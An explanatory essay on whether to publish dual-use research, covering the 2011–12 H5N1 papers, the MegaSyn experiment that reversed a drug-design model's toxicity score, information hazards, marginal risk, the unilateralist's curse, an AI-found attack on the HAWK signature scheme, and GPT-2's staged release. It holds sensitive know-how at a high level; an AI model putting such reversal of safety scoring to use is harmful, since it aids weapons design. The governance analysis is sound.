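# Deciding whether to publish AI research with possible harmful uses

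## What a publication decision involves and where the question came from

In a publication decision, researchers, or people with power over them, decide whether to release a finished result, when, in how much detail and to whom. Researchers usually send a paper to a journal or post it online without noticing that they have a choice. The choice becomes hard when the result could help someone do serious harm. Biologists, nuclear physicists and computer-security researchers faced this problem decades before AI researchers did, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

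Dual-use research is research whose results people can use both for good and to cause serious harm. For instance, a program that finds security holes in software helps the software's maker fix them and helps a thief break in. Taken literally, this definition covers a great deal of science. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the government, therefore also uses a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". This category covers work that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

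An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as an accurate recipe for a nerve agent. Correction, the usual remedy for harmful falsehoods, doesn't help because the information is true. A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, when and in what form. One such norm is that people who discover a flaw in a program tell its maker before they tell the public. A conflict of interest is an interest that tends to make a person's judgment on another's behalf less reliable. For example, a scientist might advise a journal on a paper that would embarrass a company in which the scientist owns shares.

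### Why researchers publish openly

Scientists publish by default. Jobs, tenure, grants and citations go to people who publish their findings, preferably before anyone else. Readers who have the method can repeat the experiment and catch mistakes, and others can build on the result without redoing the work. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, notes that openness can help even when findings are dangerous, because it lets other researchers work on ways to reduce the harm and lets the public discuss risks that the authors may have missed.

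AI researchers strongly embraced the default of open publication, moving much of their work from subscription journals to open venues. The main one is arXiv, a server where authors post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Many researchers also share their code, which helps others reproduce their results. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath, 2020), a report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, links the field's trouble reproducing its own results to missing code, missing datasets and failure to report how many training runs an experiment took. Companies also have a commercial reason to share code, because a firm gains a lead in the market when everyone adopts its free software.

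These habits change what a publication decision involves. Working code makes it easier to use a method after reading about it, for a misuser as much as for a colleague. A preprint removes the weeks or months before publication in which an outside reviewer might have raised a concern. Biology still had that interval in 2011, and a great deal happened during it.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011–12

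H5N1 avian influenza rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. It did not pass easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to find out, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the groups selected strains that spread between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as humans do. They then identified the mutations, put the mutated genes into a new virus and showed that those genes enabled it to spread.

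The researchers and their institutions were the first to decide whether to publish. In *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*, Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012) describe years of checks in Rotterdam: discussions with biosafety officers, outside review of the funding proposal, a Dutch government permit in 2007, and inspections by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nearly all of these checks concerned whether the group could do the work safely. The group considered whether to publish the methods and results in detail only after settling that question. They consulted staff at their funder, and in September 2011 Fouchier presented the findings, with some details left out, at a conference in Malta. At about the same time, the group submitted its paper to *Science*; Kawaoka's paper went to *Nature*.

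*Science* ran its own biosecurity review, and the US government asked the NSABB to assess both manuscripts. The board had no legal authority over either journal. Its members unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the experiments, which was advice without precedent in the life sciences. NIH announced the recommendation on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), called it "non-binding", and promised a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the two journals agreed in principle to remove the details if the government built such a mechanism.

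That condition proved to be the weak point. Fouchier and colleagues disagreed with the board but complied, and asked who needed to know. Their answer included health services in sixteen countries and territories where the virus had appeared, makers of vaccines and diagnostic tests, and laboratories whose existing strains might be one to three mutations away from spreading through the air. They added that they had used only published methods, so other virologists could do similar work without reading their paper. On 20 January 2012 they, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

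In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought twenty-two people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of affected countries. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security. In a report that the National Academies reprint, they concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to so many scattered recipients while keeping them confidential, and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. The group preferred full publication after a review of the safety questions and an effort to explain the work to the public.

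The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification. Both researchers' teams had rewritten their manuscripts by then, and board members had seen unpublished data on the virus in the wild and received a classified briefing. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the results were "not immediately enabling", because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air between ferrets. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance of the virus, and that American secrecy might damage the international cooperation on which surveillance depends.

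The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that the modified viruses were as pathogenic as the parent strain. They also doubted the benefit, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. In 2011 the board had unanimously agreed to restrict both papers. With more information, it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's. But the eighteen experts split two to one on whether Fouchier's was dangerous, even though they had all seen the same papers and received the same briefing.

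NIH accepted the new advice on 20 April, which ended American opposition. The Dutch government still held that sending the manuscript abroad required an export licence. Fouchier first vowed to submit it without one, at the risk of up to six years in prison, then applied under protest. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the licence on 27 April, citing the American board's advice among other reasons. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June.

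Erasmus went to court over whether the government could require a licence for such a paper, and a district court sided with the government in 2013. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on the ground that Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so there was nothing left to decide, which left the question of principle open.

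American officials concluded that review should begin before a manuscript is finished. A March 2012 policy directed federal funding agencies to look for dual-use risks in proposals and ongoing projects, and a later policy gave universities their own duties. The University of Wisconsin now reviews both projects and manuscripts. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*, a July 2026 paper from the university, notes that campus dual-use reviewers examined the grant and then the manuscript. But Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that even the 2024 version of the federal rules covers only government-funded research, a serious gap for any field in which private companies fund much of the work.

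### The question reaches AI

AI researchers began to argue seriously about publication after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Partnership on AI spent the next two years holding workshops on the subject, which led to its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), with six recommendations for three groups of people.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | What it asks for |
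|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Disclose more in papers | State the contribution and motive, the likely consequences, and the computing power used |
| Individual researchers | 2. Make talk about consequences normal | Hold seminars; ask colleagues and managers what uses they foresee |
| Research leaders | 3. Review consequences earlier | Raise them while a project can still change course |
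| Research leaders | 4. Commend people who identify risks | Praise candour, so that it does not cost anyone a grant or a paper |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Widen peer review | Judge how seriously authors have considered consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Set up a separate risk review | Have experts from several fields decide how, or whether, to publish a risky paper |

The figure for computing power matters because it indicates what someone would need to train a similar model for misuse. Partnership on AI wanted the depth of discussion to grow with the size of the advance, so that a researcher with a small improvement in face recognition could just cite an existing account of surveillance risks.

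The organisation kept the fifth and sixth recommendations separate so that authors would be honest about risks. If reviewers rejected papers because of the risks their authors had listed, authors would soon list fewer. Before considering refusal, the separate panel would look for a way to publish, perhaps by removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The organisation added that for most research, the responsible course was to publish as widely as possible.

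Many of the objections were already on record. In May 2020 the Montreal institute and Partnership on AI had jointly held two workshops, and Gupta and colleagues set out seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms. The norms could slow publication, take away publishers' control over what they print, and reduce innovation, with the burden falling hardest on newcomers from countries where AI research is young. They could also be unfair, since a body that can hold back findings can also shut out people whom the field already marginalises. Finally, outsiders may stop scrutinising a risky paper once a respected venue has approved it.

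Two of the objections are more serious. One is that rejected work would move to a "black market", beyond the reach of criticism. Gupta and colleagues thought this unlikely, because AI researchers need reputable publications to advance their careers. That seems too optimistic. AI researchers also read preprints, so an author rejected by a conference can post the same paper online and still gain readers and citations. The other objection is that "responsible release" gives an excuse to anyone with a private reason for silence, such as a company that wants to hide an unwelcome finding about its own model. Partnership on AI conceded much of this a year later. It observed that outsiders struggle to tell whether work is being withheld for safety or to protect trade secrets, and that many AI academics also hold company posts. It suggested that authors report any corporate edits to their papers,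 but did not settle how to enforce this.

The measures AI researchers have since taken up are easiest to see at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked for statements of broader impact in 2020 and announced a wider checklist in March 2021. ICLR, another main conference, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. These first steps came before the white paper, so it cannot explain them. It is even harder to trace whether individual researchers and their managers have followed the advice to them, since seminars and praise seldom leave a public record.

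### Who can say yes or no to an AI result

- The authors can delay a result, cut it or keep it to themselves, but once one of them has posted it nobody can reliably call it back.
- A company that employs an author can delay or veto publication through its internal review.
- A university mostly gives advice. Its ethics board can veto a study that puts participants at risk, but such boards generally do not consider later harm to society.
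- A funder can refuse money or attach conditions to it, and has most influence before the work begins.
- A conference or journal can ask for changes, delay a paper or reject it. Its veto covers only its own pages.
- A preprint server can decline to host a paper, which authors can then post elsewhere.
- An expert advisory board can only advise, though in 2011 both journals and authors went along with such advice.
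- A government can use the law, for example by requiring an export licence, and can also act as a funder.

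## Judging whether a result is dangerous to publish

Breaking the judgment into separate questions shows people where they differ, though it won't end disagreements like the one over Fouchier's bird-flu paper. Five questions cover most of what matters in judging an AI result.

1. What could someone do with the result? The answer should name a particular harm and the people who would suffer it, since someone could misuse almost any result in some way.
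2. Who would do it? A state intelligence service and a lone amateur have different aims and very different means.
3. What other skills and materials would they need? The result may be one step among twenty, or the only step they are missing.
4. How soon would they have the knowledge anyway? This is the result's counterfactual availability: the time a would-be misuser would need to get the same knowledge without the publication.
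5. Can defenders act on it? Publication may give them what they need to prevent the harm, or merely tell them about a problem that they cannot fix.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a group that cannot describe a plausible harm doesn't need to estimate how soon attackers would catch up. Most AI papers should pass at the first question, but authors often can't answer it well alone.

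### How authors can miss a hazard

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020, a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to explain how someone might misuse such software. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to test this with their program MegaSyn, which proposes molecules and scores them. MegaSyn normally lowers a molecule's score for predicted toxicity. They changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised the score, and left the program running overnight.

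MegaSyn proposed about 40,000 molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that this took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, with open-source data. The list included the nerve agent VX, although the researchers had not entered its exact structure. It also included other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than VX.

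The researchers and their colleagues admitted in a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us" (quoted in King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022). They had no warning from their ordinary work because it looked almost the same as the misuse would. VX acts on an enzyme that is also a target for Alzheimer's drugs, and the company had already used MegaSyn to design molecules for that target. The researchers knew how to predict toxicity but had always used that knowledge to avoid it. They asked the first question only when people concerned with weapons prompted them to, which is a good reason to have someone outside a project ask it routinely.

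In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins describes how the team then decided how much to disclose. They did not work out whether chemists could make the new molecules, and made none themselves. They wrote the paper with two specialists in dual-use research and left out some details from the start. *Science* rejected it. The reviewers and editors at *Nature Machine Intelligence* then asked for further cuts, even though anyone could get the datasets and software. The team withheld the designs of the molecules and refused to send them to people who emailed for them. They published the rest to warn other companies, because they thought the data, the algorithms and a powerful enough computer were now easy to get.

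Critics pressed the third question, about skills and materials. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal explains that to turn a predicted molecule into a usable one, someone has to make it, confirm its structure, measure how it behaves and handle it safely, all of which is harder for a substance that nobody has studied. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect the software, but did not show that the new molecules are toxic, since nobody made or tested them.

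The list would therefore have been of little use to an amateur without a laboratory, and a state with experienced weapons chemists could probably manage without it. It might have helped someone in between, and honest readers lost very little when it was left out, because the warning worked without it. But the most reusable thing in the paper was the idea of reversing the score, which the paper had to explain in order to give the warning.

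### Which part of a result carries the danger

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes six ways in which true information can carry risk from one person to another.

| Type | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data enable harm | The genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or the structures on MegaSyn's list |
| Idea hazard | A general idea is enough for a capable reader | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb, or rewarding toxicity |
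| Attention hazard | Publicity points people to something already known | A report that picks out the most effective of many known attacks |
| Template hazard | People copy an example or a way of working | A rival copies how a successful team organises itself |
| Signalling hazard | Communicating something reveals a quality of the sender | Able researchers avoid a topic because it also attracts cranks |
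| Evocation hazard | The manner of telling sets off harmful states of mind | A vivid account of an event has effects that dry prose would not |

Data, idea and attention hazards matter most to an author with a finished paper, because they call for different remedies. Deleting a dataset deals with a data hazard but does not remove an idea hazard. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard undermines the common defence that everything in a paper was already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through many possible methods, and an expert who singles out the best one shortens that search. Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British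 government tried to ban it.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. Information that strengthens someone who threatens us is an "enemy hazard", while a "competitiveness hazard" strengthens a rival, who may intend no harm. A company that hides a training method from its competitors is responding to a real information hazard in his sense, but if the method got out, the company would bear the loss and the public might gain. A reviewer who hears that a result is hazardous should therefore ask who would be harmed.

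Bostrom writes that the best response to hazardous information is often to do nothing, because its benefits far outweigh the risk, and that where the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to publish more. He warns that policies of secrecy have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes from access to secrets. He is equally suspicious of scholars, who tend to think their own field deserves support, and suggests bringing in less prejudiced outsiders. Both warnings apply to an AI company, whose staff may have a commercial reason to withhold a result and a professional reason to publish it.

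### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Many AI researchers took their answer to the fifth question, about defenders, from computer security. After OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, teams with similar language models argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. A group at the University of Washington used this reasoning to defend releasing Grover, a model it had designed to write fake news. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI research. They considered only whether publication increases or reduces deliberate misuse, and left its other benefits to be judged separately.

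The first factor on the attackers' side is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, learning it from one another or reading someone else's paper. The second is whether they can use what they read. That depends on whether they follow the research, how much of what they need is in the paper, and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by learning from a detector's design how to evade it.

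Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." This zone is different for each part of a publication. A new insight helps experts who narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could rewrite it from the paper, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. An author who has worked out who the misusers are can use this to decide what to leave out.

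Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. For them, Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

Software flaws do well on nearly all of these. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also quite likely to find such flaws themselves, so keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it seems to. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering does worst, because the design of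 a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is hard to prevent with a technical fix because it exploits the way people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detection software is only a limited defence. Grover's developers found that once their detector had filtered out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might mean monitoring everybody's conversations and raising many false alarms. The defenders are often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, who may learn little from a paper that would greatly help a less capable attacker. Shevlane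 and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

Their argument is convincing for impersonation and fake text, but not all AI research is of that kind. A way around the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own servers is close to a software flaw, which the company can repair for everyone at once. The same finding about a model that people have downloaded is closer to the master key, because nobody can recall existing copies, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out. The comparison with software has also become less reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), AI models now find so many bugs that the people who check and repair them struggle to keep up. If that continues,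 a repair that took weeks in 2020 may take much longer.

### Counting only the added risk

Many researchers reply that this overstates the danger of publishing, because most of the danger exists already. In their view, only marginal risk matters, meaning the risk a release adds compared with what people could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues developed the argument for models with downloadable weights, which they compared with closed models and with older technology such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured the added risk.

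*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method for assessing the risk of releasing a model, which works equally well for a paper. The assessor specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The assessor then gives evidence of the added risk, estimates how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. This is useful because it stops people from blaming a new paper for dangers that come from information anyone can already find with a search engine.

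Marginal risk is measured against a baseline that changes as new work is published. Suppose each of ten papers cuts the remaining work needed for some attack by a tenth. Every author can truthfully report a small effect, yet after the tenth paper the attack takes only 35% of the original work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it, and adds that AI developers don't share a common baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise objects to comparing each open model with the previous one, calling it a "slippery slope". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still uses marginal risk. It treats a model that merely reproduces cheap, available capabilities as adding minimal risk, but accepts that a comparison on the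 day of release cannot determine how much harm may follow later.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this should not count in the decision, and that researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five groups each publish because the other four might, they bring about the publication they predicted.

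In estimating how much a new paper would help attackers, it seems reasonable to count what is already public, since withholding the paper cannot remove it, and to give little weight to what other researchers may publish, since they may also be reasoning that someone else will publish anyway. What attackers would discover on their own also belongs in the estimate. Small additions can accumulate over many papers, so an assessor can compare the paper first with what is available today and then with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

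### A worked example

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a widely used system. Attackers would find it on their own in 12 months, and the defenders need 9 months to repair it after they learn of it. The researcher can publish at once, say nothing, or warn the defenders privately and publish after the repair. The table shows the exposure under each choice, meaning how long attackers know of the flaw before the defenders repair it. The last column repeats the calculation for a repair that takes 24 months.

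| Choice | Exposure with a 9-month repair | Exposure with a 24-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 9 months (from month 0 to month 9) | 24 months (from month 0 to month 24) |
| Say nothing | 9 months (from month 12 to month 21) | 24 months (from month 12 to month 36) |
| Warn the defenders privately | None | 12 months (from month 12 to month 24) |

Staying silent delays the exposure by a year but doesn't shorten it, because the defenders start work only when the attacks begin. Warning the defenders privately gives them a 12-month head start, which is enough time to finish the shorter repair and half of the longer one.

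These figures assume that attackers read the publication and can use it the same day, that defenders notice the first attack immediately, that the repair works completely and reaches everyone at once, and that the warning does not leak. If defenders needed six months to notice the first attack, silence would lead to 15 months of exposure instead of 9. If the warning leaked to attackers after three months, the 9-month repair would leave six months of exposure. The figures also assume that publication brings no extra help, though in practice it might. If outside volunteers cut the repair from 9 months to 5, immediate publication would lead to a shorter period of exposure than silence, though an earlier one. Finally, the example treats every month as equally harmful and assumes that someone knows the two dates, which in real cases are guesses.

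The result depends most on the fifth answer. If no repair exists, as with the habit of trusting a familiar voice, a private warning gives defenders nothing to fix. The harm then starts in month 0 if the research is published and in month 12 if it isn't. Silence delays the harm by a year, which helps only if people can use that time to prepare in some other way. If attackers would never find the flaw, silence and a private warning both leave no exposure, while immediate publication still leaves 9 months of it.

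### When several groups can publish

The example gave the decision to one researcher, but often several groups reach a result at about the same time, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that release then becomes too likely, even when every group is careful and wants only the common good, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them. The paper called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder for an object is often the one who has most overestimated its value.

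Suppose five groups hold a result whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten groups, it is 65%. If each of N groups errs with probability p, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This formula assumes that the groups err independently. Groups that read the same papers and overlook the same risks tend to err together, which lowers the chance of release towards the 10% for a single group.

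The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If a useful paper needs approval from five reviewers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. A field that responds to the curse by giving many people a veto will therefore publish fewer dangerous papers but block more useful ones.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": a group in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if every group did the same. One way to do this is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning, although the discussion may spread the dangerous information, and well-informed people may still disagree. Another is for each group to correct its own estimate privately. A group that is about to publish asks what it should believe if all the others have looked at the result and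 decided against release. In one version of their model, a group on its own should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two groups, the estimate should exceed 0.54 times the typical size of an error, and with four, it should exceed the full size of a typical error.

The third way is for each group to keep its own opinion but follow an existing institution or a majority vote or, if the groups cannot communicate, the result it would expect from a vote. Voting greatly reduces the risk of a wrong release when the groups' errors are independent. If each of five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release, the chance that three or more do so is below 1%. American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the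 next year had settled guidelines. It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to release the result excludes people who abandoned the work because they thought it dangerous, and may exclude nearly everyone the release would affect.

The main objection is that people who defy a group are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissent better than failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have gone the other way. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done more good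 than harm in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. But they doubt that scientists are still too deferential, now that prizes go to whoever is original and first.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes that last point. Dissenters still risk lawsuits and lost funding or promotion, and a general rule of deference would add to the pressure on them. The essay recommends arguing from specific harms instead. A reader's comment on it offers a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the third remedy. But this would not have helped Ellsberg, because he had to act for his opinion to matter.

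Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a better way to decide when deferring to others is worthwhile. Institutions often already correct for optimists. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of testing will follow. The curse matters most where there is no later check, and Armstrong names rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. By that standard, researchers have a strong reason to consult others before posting a dangerous method online, since nobody will test it before others can use it. They have much less reason to defer when the finding embarrasses the people who would vote on it. A company's staff should not need their colleagues' approval to think that a safety problem in its model ought to be public.

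### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced the five questions over a cryptography result. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature methods if anyone builds a powerful enough one. It was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

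HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Claude found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Restoring the original security would have required doubling the size of the keys, which Anthropic notes would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

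Anthropic published a second result at the same time, on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type. The version Claude studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often test weakened versions with fewer. Claude sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, far more than is practical, and it does not work on the full cipher.

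The case for publication rests mainly on the first and last questions. Someone who can recover a HAWK key can forge signatures, but nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, and nobody relies on seven-round AES. The defenders could act immediately and easily, because NIST holds its competition in public so that people find such flaws before adoption. If HAWK had been in use, the answers to the middle questions would have weighed against publication. Anthropic released demonstration code, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Its researcher was not a specialist in lattice cryptography, so others with a comparable model and budget might well have found the attack soon.

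Withholding the result would have been more dangerous than publishing it. If NIST had adopted HAWK without knowing about the flaw, the repair would have meant replacing HAWK in every product that used it, instead of just dropping a candidate. The worked example above uses a fixed repair time, so it doesn't account for the repair getting bigger with delay.

In a simple form of coordinated disclosure, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, then published it and notified NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. The attack left HAWK with little chance of becoming a standard, because HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, which larger keys would reduce.

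Publishing the announcement still carried some risk because it revealed that an AI model can find mathematical flaws that experts have missed. For AES, it also included the researcher's prompts and a record of the model's reasoning, which others can imitate on ciphers in actual use. Anthropic stood to gain from publishing because the result advertised its product, although it consulted academics and gave advance copies to government and industry. It left open how researchers should handle a flaw that immediately affects working systems, and thought academia, government and industry would have to help answer that question.

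## Forms of release between full publication and secrecy

Authors who think a result is too dangerous to publish in the usual way can delay it, release only part of it or limit who receives it, and they often combine these options. They can make a restricted release more open later, but they cannot undo an open one. A group that is unsure therefore has some reason to start cautiously, as long as it sets a date to reconsider.

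### The choices, from most to least open

Full publication means releasing the paper together with the code and data that others need to repeat the work. Anyone can check the result, defenders learn of it at once, and the authors get full credit. But if they have misjudged the danger, they can't undo the release.

Authors can also hold a finished paper for a set period before publishing it. Readers eventually get the full paper, so the delay does little to hinder checking of the results, but a rival may publish first and take the credit. A delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk, and outsiders may mistake it for a commercial embargo.

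In a staged release, authors publish a part or a weaker version and watch what people do with it before publishing more. They should decide in advance what to measure between stages and which findings would make them stop. There is no standard interval, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staging suits results that come in degrees, such as models of different sizes, better than a single trick that either works or doesn't. Outsiders can check only what has been published, and leaks can end the process early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

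When developers choose their own early testers, a tester may fear losing access after reporting something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

Researchers can also publish the finding with the dangerous details removed, as the MegaSyn team did with its molecules. The authors keep most of the credit, but readers can't repeat the work and must trust whoever saw the full version, so at least the reviewers should see that version. Redaction fails when an expert can work out the missing part from what remains, which was one of the WHO group's objections to redacting the bird-flu papers. If the gap is visible, imitators can also see which part matters.

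Restricted access lets approved applicants get material that is withheld from the public. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A reviewer checks this, and successful applicants sign an agreement about storing and sharing the material before they receive it. The holder can send them a copy or let them use the material on the holder's own computers, which costs more but lets the holder monitor use and cut off anyone who misbehaves. Independent researchers can still check the work, but there are fewer of them and checking takes longer. People without a well-known employer may struggle to prove that they are legitimate. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 50 people independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

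Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. The finder of a weakness identifies who can repair it and privately sends them enough detail to reproduce it. The two sides agree on a publication date, because a company with no deadline has little reason to hurry. The repairers distribute a fix, and the finder then publishes. The finder gets credit later, but often with the repairers' confirmation that the weakness was real. The method fails if nobody can make a repair, if word gets out early, or if attackers find the weakness first. Coordinated disclosure was easy with HAWK, which had a known group of designers and no users.

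Authors can also announce a result without explaining how they got it, perhaps by showing test scores or sample outputs. This warns the public, but outsiders can't check the result and may take the announcement for advertising. The main danger is that capable rivals learn the goal is reachable. Authors can protect their claim to be first by posting a cryptographic fingerprint of the manuscript, a short string computed from the file. This lets them prove later that they had the paper on that date, though not that it was correct.

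Secrecy keeps a result from people who would have read the paper, but not from those who discover it independently. Defenders get no warning, the authors get no credit, and nobody corrects their errors, including any error about how dangerous the result is. Another group may later publish the same result without precautions. Secrecy also depends on the discretion of everyone who knows the result, including people who have since changed jobs.

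### GPT-2: a staged release in 2019

OpenAI used several of these forms for GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the large one, the training code and the dataset (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

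OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give AI researchers time to discuss what to do. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. OpenAI introduced the plan to release the model in stages only in May.

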